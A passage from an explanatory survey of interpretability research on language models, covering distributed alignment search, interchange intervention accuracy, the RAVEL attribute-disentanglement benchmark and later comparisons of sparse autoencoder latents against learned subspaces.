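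If the subspace size k is too small, the subspace may miss part of the variable, but if it fills the whole space, the method becomes whole-state patching. Boundless DAS, a later version, also learns k. Multi-task DAS also trains the swap to leave other attributes unchanged. The restriction to rotations matters because a sufficiently flexible map could make almost any label pass the test.

### Comparing causal models that all solve the task

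Geiger, Wu and colleagues first used DAS on a task with four objects, where the network has to decide whether (w = x) = (y = z). For example, A, B, C, D is True because both pairs are unequal. They trained a small network to solve the task perfectly and compared three causal models:

- The first computes whether w = x and whether y = z, and then compares the results.
- The second computes only whether w = x and leaves everything else to the final step.
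- The third stores only the identity of w and does the rest in the final step.

All three models give correct answers on every input, so the network's ordinary outputs can't distinguish them. Swaps are useful here because the models predict different results when an intermediate value changes.

In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, the first model reached an IIA of 100% and the second reached 90%. The third reached 52%, about what guessing would give on a task with two possible outputs. A search over groups of neurons without rotation reached only 60% for the first model.

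The relation w = x is also part of the first model, so the subspace that DAS found for it there should have worked almost perfectly for the second model too. The 90% score probably means that training settled on a worse subspace. A low DAS score therefore doesn't prove that the network lacks the variable, because the search may have failed.

### A feature that holds the ingredients

The second task used pairs of sentences that differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. If the sentences contain "not", the relation reverses. A natural causal model has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences are negated. In a version of BERT trained on this task, DAS found subspaces for the two variables with an IIA of 100%.

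The first subspace, labelled "lexical entailment", apparently stored which two words the sentences contained, and later layers used them to work out the relation. The label had seemed right until Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a second rotation inside the subspace and divided it into one part for each word, with an IIA of 97–98%. But in the task with four objects, the same procedure on the subspace for w = x stayed at chance (about 51%), so that subspace seemed to hold the relation itself.

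A "carry" feature could similarly contain the two ones digits. Swapping the whole feature from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 would give later layers the digits 0 and 7, so they would compute no carry and the network would output 32, as it would if the feature held only the carry. The researcher can distinguish these cases by swapping only the part for one number. Changing the second number's digit from 5 to 7 gives the later layers 7 and 7, so the answer stays 42. Changing the first number's digit from 7 to 0 gives them 0 and 5, so the answer becomes 32. A feature that held only the carry would have no parts that behave like this.

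### Testing a given feature and training one to pass

If a researcher labels an existing SAE latent "carry", every test pair tests that label, because the latent doesn't depend on the pairs. With DAS, the researcher starts with the label and trains a subspace until swaps give the predicted outputs. A high score then shows that some subspace at this location can act as the carry. That subspace may be very different from the SAE latent, so the score doesn't show that the latent acts as the carry.

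DAS might also score well by fitting peculiarities of the training pairs, because training adjusts many numbers. A single direction in BERT's 768-dimensional state has 767 adjustable numbers, and a 256-dimensional subspace has about 131,000 (256 × 512). The main IIA scores that Geiger, Wu and colleagues report for the four-object and sentence tasks come from training data, so they could be somewhat too high.

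Testing on held-out pairs reveals this kind of overfitting. Researchers should also set aside pairs for choosing the layer and the size of the subspace. For the task with four objects, Chang and colleagues trained DAS with 16 subspace sizes at each of three layers, giving 48 candidates for each variable. They used one set of pairs for training, a second to choose the best candidate and a third to measure its IIA, which averaged 99.7%.

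Held-out pairs don't help rule out a rival label if they come from the same source as the training pairs. If swapping the carry should give the same output as swapping the whole answer in every training pair, the same will be true of the held-out pairs, and a subspace that encodes the whole answer will pass the test for the carry on both sets.

Another control is to swap random subspaces of the same size. On average, a random subspace with k of d dimensions contains k/d of the squared difference between the two states. With 256 of 768 dimensions, that is a third, which may be enough to change some answers. If random subspaces score nearly as well as the trained one, the score mostly reflects how much of the state the researcher copied. This control is weak for a single direction, because a random direction contains almost none of the difference. A stricter comparison is to train a direction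 for each rival label, with the same number of pairs and the same settings, and test them all on pairs for which the labels predict different answers.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues also ran DAS on networks with random weights, which were right half the time. In small networks, DAS could not raise the IIA. But when they made the hidden layer orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, the IIA rose, because the larger layer gave the search more random structure to exploit. A researcher who finds a good subspace in a large model should therefore check how well DAS does on an untrained copy of that model.

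Each score also needs a baseline for chance. If the task has two possible outputs, a swap that produces a random one is right half the time. If the outputs are sums of two-digit numbers, a random output is almost never right, but swapping a feature that has no effect still gives the right output for every pair in which both inputs have the same carry.

Chang and colleagues also tested DAS on a small recurrent network that adds two four-bit binary numbers. DAS found subspaces for the three internal carries, with an average IIA of 99.1% on held-out pairs when sensitivity and invariance were weighted equally. This network reads one pair of bits at a time, starting with the lowest, so any information it uses about earlier bits has to pass through its state. A transformer can attend to all the earlier digits, so it has less need to store a carry.

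### What exact agreement would establish

Geiger and colleagues (2021) explain what a perfect match would mean for a network that adds three digits, x + y + z. Their causal model first computes S = x + y and then adds z. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), replacing the base's S with the source's should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the network agrees with the causal model for every possible base and source, both for swaps of the part aligned with S and for swaps of the part aligned with z, then the causal model is a "constructive abstraction" of the network.

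This would establish all three claims in the label "x + y", at least as far as they affect the output on this task. The feature would differ between inputs with different sums, and the network would use it as the sum. The feature could still correlate with z, but swapping it would never affect the output in the way that changing z would.

Researchers can check every case only for small tasks. A task with three digits has 1,000 inputs and therefore a million combinations of base and source. In their theoretical paper, Geiger and colleagues verify a network they built by hand for the task with four objects, using three possible shapes. The 81 possible inputs give 6,561 swaps for each relation, and another 531,441 when the two relations take their values from different sources. Two-digit addition already has about 100 million combinations for a single variable, and a complete check is impossible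 for ordinary text.

Even exact agreement has limits:

- It doesn't single out one causal model. A model with only an input and an output also matches any network that always answers correctly, although it says nothing about what happens in between.
- It covers only values that the feature takes on real inputs. A feature could pass every swap and still have unexpected effects when a researcher steers it to ten times its usual value.
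- It covers only the inputs of the task. A feature that acts as a carry in "17 + 25" might do something else in a sentence about train times.

The alignment can also fail before the researcher makes any swap. If the feature has exactly the same value on an input with a carry and on one without, no rule can translate its values into "carry" and "no carry".

### What partial agreement leaves open

Most networks don't match a causal model exactly, and an IIA of 90%, for example, is only an average. The failures could be scattered at random, or they could include every case of one important kind. The theory also allows stricter measures, such as the largest disagreement on any intervention, under which a single clear failure would count against the label.

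Chang and colleagues state that a high IIA supports an alignment on the pairs the researcher evaluated, but does not by itself establish an exact or constructive abstraction. Even a feature that passes on all of 1,000 independent held-out pairs could still fail on up to about 0.3% of similar pairs, by the 3/n rule, and on any share of pairs of another kind. The rule also assumes that the researcher fixed the number of pairs in advance rather than stopping when the result looked good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this problem with "anytime-valid" evaluation of causal claims, whose statistical guarantee holds whenever the researcher decides to stop.

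An intermediate score can also help the researcher find a better label. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 Small to evaluate a logical formula, (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, where each part is true half the time. They used DAS to look for the formula's final value and found a subspace at one early position with an IIA of about 78%, well above chance. A researcher might have labelled this subspace "the answer" and attributed the failures to noise.

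To see where it failed, Li and colleagues tested inputs in pairs and connected a pair if swaps in both directions gave the predicted results. They then looked for a large group of inputs with at least 98% of the possible connections. For nearly all the inputs in this group, "o₁ and o₂" was false, so the final value equaled o₃. The subspace seemed to represent o₃ and nothing else about the answer.

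A calculation supports this explanation. If the subspace represents only o₃, a swap gives the wrong result in two cases. In the first, "o₁ and o₂" is false in the base, and the source output is true only because "o₁ and o₂" is true in the source (3/4 × 1/8 of pairs). In the second, "o₁ and o₂" is true in the base, which keeps the output true although the source output is false (1/4 × 3/8). These cases total 19% of pairs, so the expected IIA is 81%, close to the observed 78%.

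The subspace also scored well among the remaining inputs, where "o₁ and o₂" is true. That result is weak evidence, because the formula is true for all of these inputs and a swap with no effect would pass. Most failures occurred when the base came from one group and the source from the other. Li and colleagues therefore added "o₁ and o₂" to the causal model as a separate variable, ran DAS again, and found a subspace for it with a nearly perfect IIA at a later position. They also identified o₁ as a separate step by repeating the procedure on a weaker match in an earlier layer.

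## RAVEL: testing that a swap changes one attribute and no other

After reading "Paris", a language model may need the city's country, its continent or its language, depending on how the sentence continues. A feature labelled "continent" should carry only the continent. In 2024, Huang and colleagues published RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models), a benchmark for finding such features. Its scores measure how often swapping a feature changes the attribute in its label, and how often the swap leaves the other attributes unchanged.

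### Entities, prompts and splits

RAVEL covers five kinds of entity, with 23 attributes in total. Every entity has a value for each attribute of its kind.

| Kind | Attributes | Entities | Prompt templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Country, continent, language, time zone, latitude, longitude | 3,552 | 150 |
| Nobel laureate | Field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender | 928 | 100 |
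| Verb | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular | 986 | 60 |
| Physical object | Biological category, colour, size, texture | 563 | 60 |
| Occupation | Duty, industry, work location, gender bias | 799 | 50 |

"Gender bias" here means the pronoun that the model tends to use for someone in the occupation.

RAVEL uses two kinds of prompt. An attribute prompt is text to be completed with one attribute of an entity, written either in plain words ("Paris is in the continent of") or as an unfinished data record with an empty field for the continent. Some attribute prompts include a solved example about another entity. An entity prompt, such as "Tokyo is a large city", mentions the entity but isn't meant to elicit any attribute. Huang and colleagues took the entity prompts from Wikipedia.

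RAVEL tested methods on Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model that Meta released in 2023. To focus on facts the model gets right, the paper kept the entities and templates on which the model was most accurate. That left 2,800 entities, including 800 cities. The model's accuracy on the remaining prompts was 94% to 97%, depending on the kind of entity.

Each method is trained on half of the data, tuned on a quarter and tested on the last quarter. The test uses new entities with familiar templates in the Entity setting, and new templates with familiar entities in the Context setting.

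The Entity setting is more informative about a label. Huang and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read each attribute from the model's state in layer 7. In the Context setting, nearly all were perfect, even for the birth years of Nobel laureates. On new entities, accuracy was 96% for continent, 60% for language and 1% for birth year. A classifier trained on Paris can memorise that this vector goes with "French" without finding anything that French-speaking cities have in common.

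### One swap and two questions

A researcher could test a feature labelled "continent" with Paris as the base and Tokyo as the source. They would record the feature's value at the last token of "Tokyo" in "Tokyo is a large city", then insert that value at the last token of "Paris" in a run on "Paris is in the continent of". Llama 2 splits "Paris" into "Par" and "is", so the swap happens at the second of these tokens. If the label is right, the model's answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia".

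Next, the researcher inserts the same value into a run on "People in Paris speak". This time the answer should remain "French". If it changes to "Japanese", the feature also carries information about the language.

The model can complete the sentence about Tokyo without naming the continent, so it doesn't need to prepare "Asia" as an answer. The swap works only if the feature encodes the continent anyway.

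In one test item that Huang and colleagues published with their code, the question is which country Tokyo is in, and the source is a phrase about Vancouver. The item lists "Canada" as the correct answer if the researcher swaps a "country" feature, and "Japan" if the swapped feature is for any other attribute. The same pair of inputs can therefore test whether one feature changes the country in the answer and whether another leaves it unchanged.

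### Cause, Iso and their average

Let F be the feature for attribute A, and let n be the number of attributes that this kind of entity has. Write q(A, b) for a prompt that asks about attribute A of the base entity b, and A(b) for the correct answer. The source entity is s. The scores are

Cause(A) = share of swaps for which N(q(A, b), with F ← F(s)) = A(s)

Iso(A) = 1/(n − 1) × Σ over B ≠ A of the share of swaps for which N(q(B, b), with F ← F(s)) = B(b)

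Disentangle(A) = (Cause(A) + Iso(A)) / 2

Here N(…) is the model's output after the swap. Cause measures how often the answer about the labelled attribute changes to the source's answer. Iso, short for isolation, measures how often the answers about the other attributes stay the same as the base's. Huang and colleagues compute the overall result by averaging Disentangle over the attributes of each kind of entity and then over the five kinds.

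A feature can score 50% on Disentangle, the average of Cause and Iso, without isolating the labelled attribute. A feature that has no effect changes no attribute, so its Cause is 0 and its Iso is 1. A feature that contains everything about the entity would, in the ideal case, turn every answer about Paris into the answer about Tokyo, so its Cause would be 1 and its Iso 0.

These figures assume that the base and source entities have different values for the attribute. The published results suggest that this holds for the Cause tests, at least for the size of objects. Objects have only four possible sizes, so if pairs were chosen at random, at least a quarter of them would have the same size, and a feature with no effect would have a Cause of 25% or more. But one method found a "size" feature with an Iso of 98% and a Cause of only 2%.

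The model also gets about 5% of the prompts wrong before any swap. If some of these are among the test items, doing nothing would score slightly less than 50%, perhaps 48%.

Iso is itself an average, so it can hide a feature's effect on the one correlated attribute that matters. Suppose a "country" feature always changes the language as well, but none of the other four city attributes. Its Iso would be 80%, and with a perfect Cause its Disentangle score would be 90%. The label "country" would still be wrong, but only the separate score for language would show this.

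### How the methods choose a feature

Huang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing what to swap in the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name.

- Full replacement copies the whole vector, whatever the attribute.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. A classifier then learns to predict the attribute from these components, with a penalty that keeps most of its weights at zero. The feature consists of the components with a large enough weight.
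- The sparse autoencoder has 16,384 latents. For each kind of entity, Huang and colleagues trained one on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, then chose latents with the same kind of classifier.
- A relaxed linear adversarial probe (RLAP) looks for a subspace whose removal makes it hard for a linear classifier to predict the attribute.
- Differential binary masking (DBM) learns which individual neurons to swap so that the answer about the attribute changes to the source's.
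- Distributed alignment search (DAS) does the same for a subspace, so the feature need not line up with neurons.
- Multi-task DBM and multi-task DAS also learn to leave the answers about other attributes unchanged.

The classifier that chooses components or latents is not trained to exclude those that track a correlated attribute. For example, a latent that responds to French-speaking cities helps predict that a city is in France, so the classifier may well include it in a "country" feature.

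The autoencoder has another disadvantage here because Huang and colleagues decode all its latents after the swap, which adds its reconstruction error to every result. The other methods leave everything outside the feature intact.

Ordinary DAS can be too broad for a different reason. Its training only rewards a change in the answer about the labelled attribute. If a subspace changes "France" to "Japan" and also changes "French" to "Japanese", the second change costs nothing. Multi-task DAS, which Huang and colleagues introduced with RAVEL, adds that cost. Its loss is

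L = L_cause(A) + 1/(n − 1) × Σ over B ≠ A of L_iso(B)

L_cause is the ordinary DAS loss, the cross-entropy for the source's answer to questions about A. L_iso is the cross-entropy for the base's answer to questions about another attribute B. For a "country" feature, the training data therefore includes questions about which language is spoken in Paris, with Tokyo as the source, where the correct output is still "French".

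Huang and colleagues tried subspaces of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions for DAS and multi-task DAS. Swapping more dimensions generally raised Cause and lowered Iso. For most attributes, 512 or 2,048 dimensions gave a better Disentangle score than the smaller sizes. The model's state has 4,096 dimensions, so these larger subspaces take up an eighth or half of it. The comparison includes no random subspaces of the same size, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from size alone.

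### Scores on Llama 2 7B

The first two columns of figures are the average Disentangle scores, in percent, that Huang and colleagues report. The last two columns subtract 50 from those scores to compare them with doing nothing, for which Huang and colleagues give no score.

| Method | Entity | Context | Entity minus 50 | Context minus 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | 40.5 | 39.5 | −9.5 | −10.5 |
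| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 | −10.5 | −10.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 | −1.4 | −3.2 |
| RLAP | 48.8 | 50.9 | −1.2 | +0.9 |
| DBM | 52.2 | 49.8 | +2.2 | −0.2 |
| Multi-task DBM | 53.7 | 53.9 | +3.7 | +3.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | +6.5 | +7.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 | +10.1 | +15.6 |

Only the two versions of DAS are clearly better than doing nothing. In the Entity setting, the methods that learn from the results of swaps all score higher than those that learn only to predict the attribute or rebuild the vector. The same is true in the Context setting, except that RLAP scores slightly higher than DBM.

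Full replacement falls well short of its ideal 50%. If the base and source entities always have different values, Cause and Iso add up to the share of answers that fit one or the other. In the Entity setting they add up to 81%, so about 19% fit neither. Some of these are the model's ordinary mistakes, and others may come from joining the last token of one name to the first tokens of another. PCA scores about the same, probably because it usually did best with the largest number of components, which means copying most of the vector.

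A Disentangle score near 50% can come from features that change too much or from features that do almost nothing. On new cities, the autoencoder's "country" latents had a Cause of 70% and an Iso of 40%, so swapping them often changed other attributes too. Its "language" latents had a Cause of 5% and an Iso of 92%, so swapping them had almost no effect. Yet the two Disentangle scores were close, at 55% for country and 48% for language.

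The benefit of multi-task training is clearest for cities. These are the scores on new cities, in percent:

| Attribute | DAS: Cause | DAS: Iso | Multi-task DAS: Cause | Multi-task DAS: Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86 | 67 | 69 | 92 |
| Country | 84 | 30 | 66 | 83 |
| Language | 74 | 36 | 52 | 86 |
| Latitude | 63 | 53 | 48 | 91 |
| Longitude | 57 | 50 | 46 | 93 |
| Time zone | 74 | 71 | 62 | 93 |

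On average, multi-task training raised Iso from 51% to 90% and lowered Cause from 73% to 57%. This is a good trade, but the features are still far from isolating single attributes. If failures were independent, only about a third of the swaps (0.57 × 0.90⁵) would change the labelled attribute and leave the other five unchanged. The real share could be higher or lower, because failures probably cluster.

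Cities were also the easiest type of entity. Multi-task DAS changed the labelled attribute of new entities more than half the time for only seven of the 23 attributes: the continent, country, language and time zone of cities, the field and gender of laureates, and the gender bias of occupations. Its Disentangle score was below 50% for six attributes. It often did much worse on new entities than on new templates. For example, the "colour" feature's Cause score was 62% for objects that appeared in training and 20% for those that didn't.

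### Verbs, where almost nothing separated

For verbs, multi-task DAS scored 49.5% in the Entity setting, slightly worse than doing nothing. Its average Iso was 90%, but its average Cause was 9%. Ordinary DAS had the opposite problem on some attributes. Its "past tense" feature had a Cause of 92% and an Iso of 12%. Adding the Iso requirement lowered Cause to 1% and raised Iso to 88%. Training with this requirement seems to have produced a feature that did almost nothing, instead of one that replaced the whole verb.

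The problem may lie more with the hypothesis than with the search. If a researcher swaps "talk" into a sentence about "walk", a "past tense" feature should change "walked" to "talked" but leave "walks" unchanged. A model that forms both words from the verb itself doesn't need to store the past tense separately. It may work out the ending only when the prompt requires it. PCA, which copied most of the vector, changed the past tense in 95% of swaps, so the information was present at this token but wasn't organised into RAVEL's attributes.

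Birth-year swaps failed differently. On new laureates, no method, including PCA, had a Cause score above 2.3%. Copying almost everything at this token didn't transfer the year, so a better subspace at the same place probably wouldn't either. The model may use other tokens of the name, or combine the name's tokens in a later layer.

### Attributes that stayed together

Among city attributes, country and language were especially hard to separate, as were latitude and longitude. When Huang and colleagues trained DAS on one attribute of either pair, the feature also changed the other attribute, and multi-task DAS couldn't fully isolate them. All five methods that learned from attribute labels or swaps had trouble with these pairs. Language and continent, however, could be separated.

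Correlation between the attributes could explain the result for country and language, but not for latitude and longitude. Huang and colleagues included latitude and longitude because these two attributes are less correlated than the other pairs they discuss, but both have numbers as answers. Perhaps the model stores a city's position in a form that mixes the two coordinates, or perhaps the features partly control how the model produces numbers.

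Ordinary DAS also tended to change the continent and time zone no matter which attribute it targeted. Swapping its "continent" feature changed the time zone 62% of the time. Many of the expected time zones begin with the continent, as in "Europe/Paris", so part of this effect comes from the answer format.

Separation also depended on the layer. For the "country" feature of multi-task DAS, Cause was low in early layers because the features didn't work on new cities. Cause became fairly high at layer 8, and Iso rose from about 50% there to 80% at layer 16. A researcher who tested only layer 8 might conclude that the model doesn't separate country from the other attributes, though it does at layer 16. At layer 8, the vector may still mainly identify the city, and later layers may compute the attributes from it.

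### What a low Iso can mean

Suppose a "country" feature has a high Cause score but an Iso score of 30%. If the researcher started with an existing feature, such as an SAE latent that someone had already labelled, the label is probably too narrow. The feature might represent country and language together, or the identity of the city. This conclusion holds whether or not the model has a cleaner feature elsewhere.

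If the researcher trained the feature to match the label, a low Iso may result from a poor search. The "country" feature found by ordinary DAS had this Iso of 30%, but multi-task DAS found another in the same model with an Iso of 83%. The location of the swap can also matter. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to choose both the tokens and the subspace. For cities in Llama 3 8B, a version that treated the base and source sentences alike had an average Disentangle score of 84%, compared with 67% for multi-task DAS at a fixed token.

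A more powerful search can also succeed for the wrong reason. Sun and colleagues warn that such methods may steer the model to the right answer without uncovering how it works. Their network had access to both sentences and could have learned to make an effective swap only when the question was about the target attribute. It would then have scored very well without finding a feature, so they hid the question from the network.

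The remaining explanation is that the model doesn't represent the attributes separately. It is some evidence for this when several methods fail on the same pair. Sun and colleagues also found, in a different model, that the subspaces their network learned for latitude and longitude were very similar. But all of these methods search for linear subspaces or sets of neurons, so they could all miss attributes that the model separates nonlinearly.

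Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026), in *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, used Cause and Iso to study how Qwen3 models represent what kind of thing an entity is. They found the same ambiguity and concluded that either the model entangles this information with other facts about the entity, or current search methods are too imprecise to separate them. Swapping subspaces in several adjacent layers at once improved their scores, mainly by raising Iso, so the search was at least part of the problem.

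A high Iso score also needs checking, because it can result from a swap that has little effect on any answer. Zhang and colleagues often found high Iso scores in late layers, where Cause could be close to zero. By those layers, the model has probably copied the information it needs to later tokens, so changing the entity's token no longer has much effect.

### When one attribute follows from another

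According to *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders that includes RAVEL's test, an ideal intervention could make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. That combination is conceivable, but a Paris in both Japan and Europe is harder to make sense of. A "country" feature must produce that result to get a perfect Iso, because continent is one of the other five attributes.

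Iso therefore relies on the network looking up each attribute separately. If the network instead derives the continent from the country, a correct "country" feature gets a lower Iso score. The table shows the expected results under three hypotheses when a researcher swaps a feature from Tokyo into a prompt about Paris.

| Feature swapped | Question | Separate attributes | Continent worked out from country | One feature holds both |
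|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Country" | Continent | Europe | Asia | Asia |
| "Continent" | Country | France | France | Japan |

Only the first hypothesis gives a perfect Iso score in both rows. But both labels could also be correct under the second, which the researcher can distinguish from the third by comparing the effects of the two swaps. If swapping "country" changes the continent but swapping "continent" doesn't change the country, the network probably computes the continent from the country.

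This comparison works best for features fixed in advance. If the network works out language from country, ordinary DAS could learn to change the language by swapping the country. The resulting "language" feature would change both, even though the network has a later step for language alone. Either explanation could therefore account for why each DAS feature in the country–language pair also changed the other attribute.

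Researchers who edit facts in language models often want changes that Iso penalizes. If an edit moves a city to another country, the model should also revise whatever follows from that. Huang and colleagues note that the editing benchmarks MQuAKE and RippleEdits account for such entailments, whereas RAVEL focuses on separating attributes. For testing a label, a fair compromise is to leave entailed attributes out of the Iso average and report them separately, alongside each causal model's prediction.

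### One model, one token position and the best layer

The 2024 scores cover only Llama 2 7B, which is now an old model. Huang and colleagues expect that different methods could work best on models with other architectures or training, and advise researchers to build a new version of the benchmark for each model they study. The scores also come from a single run of each method, so the 1.5-point gap between DBM and multi-task DBM in the Entity setting could be due to chance.

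Huang and colleagues made every swap at the last token of the entity's name because earlier studies suggest that models gather information about an entity there. They acknowledge that an attribute may be spread over several tokens or layers. A swap at one token leaves the rest of the name in place, so if "Paris" is split into "Par" and "is", later layers can still use information from "Par" after a swap at "is". This probably lowers the Cause score most for long names.

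The choice of layer is less clear. The main text gives each method's highest test score over all layers, while the appendix lists layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for everything else. Choosing a layer by its test score makes results look better than they would on new data, though the effect should be small with thousands of test items per kind of entity. The bigger problem is that the best layer's score shows only that the model separates the attributes in at least one layer, so someone who wants to monitor a "country" feature in layer 8 would need the scores for that layer.

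## How sparse autoencoder latents and learned subspaces have scored since RAVEL

In RAVEL's first results, sparse autoencoder latents scored slightly below a baseline of no intervention, and DAS subspaces scored above it. But Huang and colleagues trained their own autoencoders on only 100,000 sentences each, so the latents may have scored low because the autoencoders were poor. Researchers have since run similar tests with public autoencoders, on other models, and with other ways of choosing latents.

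### Four public autoencoders for GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested four public autoencoders on two attributes, country and continent. GPT-2 small answers few factual questions correctly, so they put five solved examples before each question and kept only the cities whose country and continent it got right. They also dropped every city whose name takes more than one token, which left 40 cities.

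For each autoencoder, they trained a mask that selects which latents to swap. The "country" mask should change the country and preserve the continent, and the "continent" mask should do the reverse. As a baseline, they trained masks over neurons in the same way, and they used DAS to measure how well any linear features could do. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after swaps in layer 1. Three of the autoencoders come from Bloom and Apollo.

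| Features | "Country" swap: country changes | "Country" swap: continent stays | "Continent" swap: continent changes | "Continent" swap: country stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 99 |
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 48 | 97 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 49 | 97 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 37 | 52 |
| Apollo SAE, first version | 84 | 24 | 24 | 81 |
| Apollo SAE, second version | 86 | 33 | 32 | 82 |

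Only the OpenAI autoencoder matched the neurons, and no autoencoder came close to DAS. Matching the neurons may not mean much, because their "country" mask copied nearly all of the neurons (89%) and their "continent" mask copied few (12%). The test used all 1,600 ordered pairs of the 40 cities, including pairs on the same continent, for which the correct continent is the same whichever city is used. If slightly under half of the pairs share a continent, copying everything for "country" and nothing for "continent" would give roughly the neurons' row of the table. The OpenAI autoencoder's row looks almost the same.

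The DAS scores can't come from such a shortcut, but they are probably too high. Chaudhary and Geiger split the pairs at random, to give the autoencoders the best chance, so the same cities appear in training and testing. The model's state has 768 dimensions, enough to sort 40 cities into almost any groups. A "country" subspace that works for these cities may not work for a new one, as RAVEL's harder Entity setting showed for Llama 2.

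Poor reconstruction was part of the autoencoders' problem. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the layer 1 state with the OpenAI autoencoder's reconstruction, without swapping anything, the model still got 95% of its answers right. It got about half right with Bloom's autoencoder and almost none with the second Apollo autoencoder, though that last result is hard to reconcile with the 86% in the table. Reconstruction error can therefore explain much of Bloom's low score but little of OpenAI's.

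### Dictionaries built from known answers

DAS shows that suitable subspaces exist, but it searches for them using the answers that the test checks for, which an autoencoder is never given. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) proposed a standard of comparison that is closer in form to an autoencoder. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". They described each sentence by three attributes: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first.

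They built a dictionary with one vector for each value of each attribute. The vector for "the single name is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where this is true, minus the average over all sentences:

u(Mary) = E[a | single name = Mary] − E[a]

An edit changes the single name from Mary to Alex by subtracting u(Mary) from the activation and adding u(Alex). It counts as accurate if the model then predicts the same next word as it does with the activation from the real sentence about Alex.

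For an autoencoder, the same edit removes one latent and adds another. Makelov and colleagues chose these latents in two ways. The first method picks whichever latents bring the activation closest to the one from the real sentence, regardless of what they represent. The second picks the latents whose activity best matches the attribute value, so only latents with a suitable label qualify.

An autoencoder could cheat on this test. If it had one latent for every combination of two names and an order (about 100,000 in this task), removing one and adding another would replace the whole activation and separate nothing. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. A latent's weight is

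weight(i) = (fᵢuᵢ)ᵀ(â − b) / ‖â − b‖²

where fᵢ is its activation, uᵢ its direction, â the reconstruction and b the decoder's constant. The weights of all active latents add up to 1, so a good edit has high accuracy and removes a small weight.

Standard autoencoders did much worse than the supervised dictionary. Two newer designs, gated and top-k, were competitive with it, especially when any latent could qualify. The top-k design keeps only a fixed number of latents active, which Makelov and colleagues set to three, the number of attributes.

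This result is better than the one for cities, but the conditions were favourable. These autoencoders had trained only on sentences of this one type. Standard autoencoders trained on general web text did even worse than those trained on the task. The known attributes came from an earlier, detailed study of how GPT-2 small solves the task, and no such study exists for most labels.

### Three city attributes in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1

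Besides the addition task described earlier, the benchmark *MIB* includes a version of RAVEL with the country, continent and language of cities. Mueller and colleagues ran it on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the public autoencoder collections Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Half of the source prompts ask about a different attribute from the base prompt, and the rest are Wikipedia sentences that mention the source city.

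Half of the base prompts ask about the attribute that the swap should change, and half ask about another attribute. As in RAVEL, a method that changes nothing and one that changes everything therefore each score about 50%, or a little more if some pairs share a value. The table gives the percentage interchange intervention accuracy at each method's best layer. A trained mask selected the neurons, principal components and latents.

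| Method | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Principal components | 70 | 53 | 56 | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| SAE latents | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Full vector | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

The latents scored 10 points higher than the full vector on continent, and from 1 point lower to 4 points higher on country and language. In Llama, they scored lower than the neurons on all three attributes. In Gemma, they scored 1 point higher than the neurons on continent and language, and 9 points lower on country.

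The same pattern appears beyond facts about cities. Mueller and colleagues looked for a feature in Gemma that holds the position of the correct choice in multiple-choice questions. DAS reached 93% at its best layer, neurons 84%, the full vector 77% and SAE latents 65%. They conclude that, across all tasks, SAE latents are no better than neurons as units for locating a known variable. They did not search exhaustively for the best settings of any method, so the scores could rise.

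DAS scored clearly higher, but its 64% to 70% for country and language is still far below what a clean feature would score. Its 67% for country in Gemma means that a third of the swaps either failed to change the country or changed an answer that should have stayed the same.

### Adding non-linear functions to DAS

DAS can miss attributes that a model separates nonlinearly. In a 2025 competition based on *MIB*, a team led by Lea Hirlimann tried two nonlinear extensions of DAS. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

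The simpler method passes the DAS features through tanh, a function that squashes each value into the range from −1 to 1. The other passes them through a small network first:

h = GeLU(W₁x), then x̂ = tanh(W₂h)

where x holds the features, W₁ and W₂ are learned weights and GeLU is a smooth function that suppresses negative values. The team applied the network only during training.

On Llama 3.1 8B, both methods raised the best score for continent from 83% to 89%. The simpler one also raised the score for country from 64% to 79% and for language from 70% to 79%, and the other scored within a point of it on all three attributes. These are the largest gains over DAS on this task so far, but they come from one team and one model.

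Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough function could learn to compute the variable itself, in which case a high score would be little evidence about the model. They call for more controls. The addition results are a partial control. If the extra flexibility could produce any variable, it should also have produced the carry, but the simpler method scored 65% there, the same as DAS. This check would matter most for the more flexible method, but the team did not report its score on that task.

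### Scores from SAEBench in 2026

The RAVEL test in *SAEBench* trains a yes-or-no mask over the latents, copies the selected ones from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and decodes the modified latents into a new state for the model. The score is the average of Cause and Isolation (*SAEBench*'s name for Iso), so, again, a swap with no effect gets about 50%.

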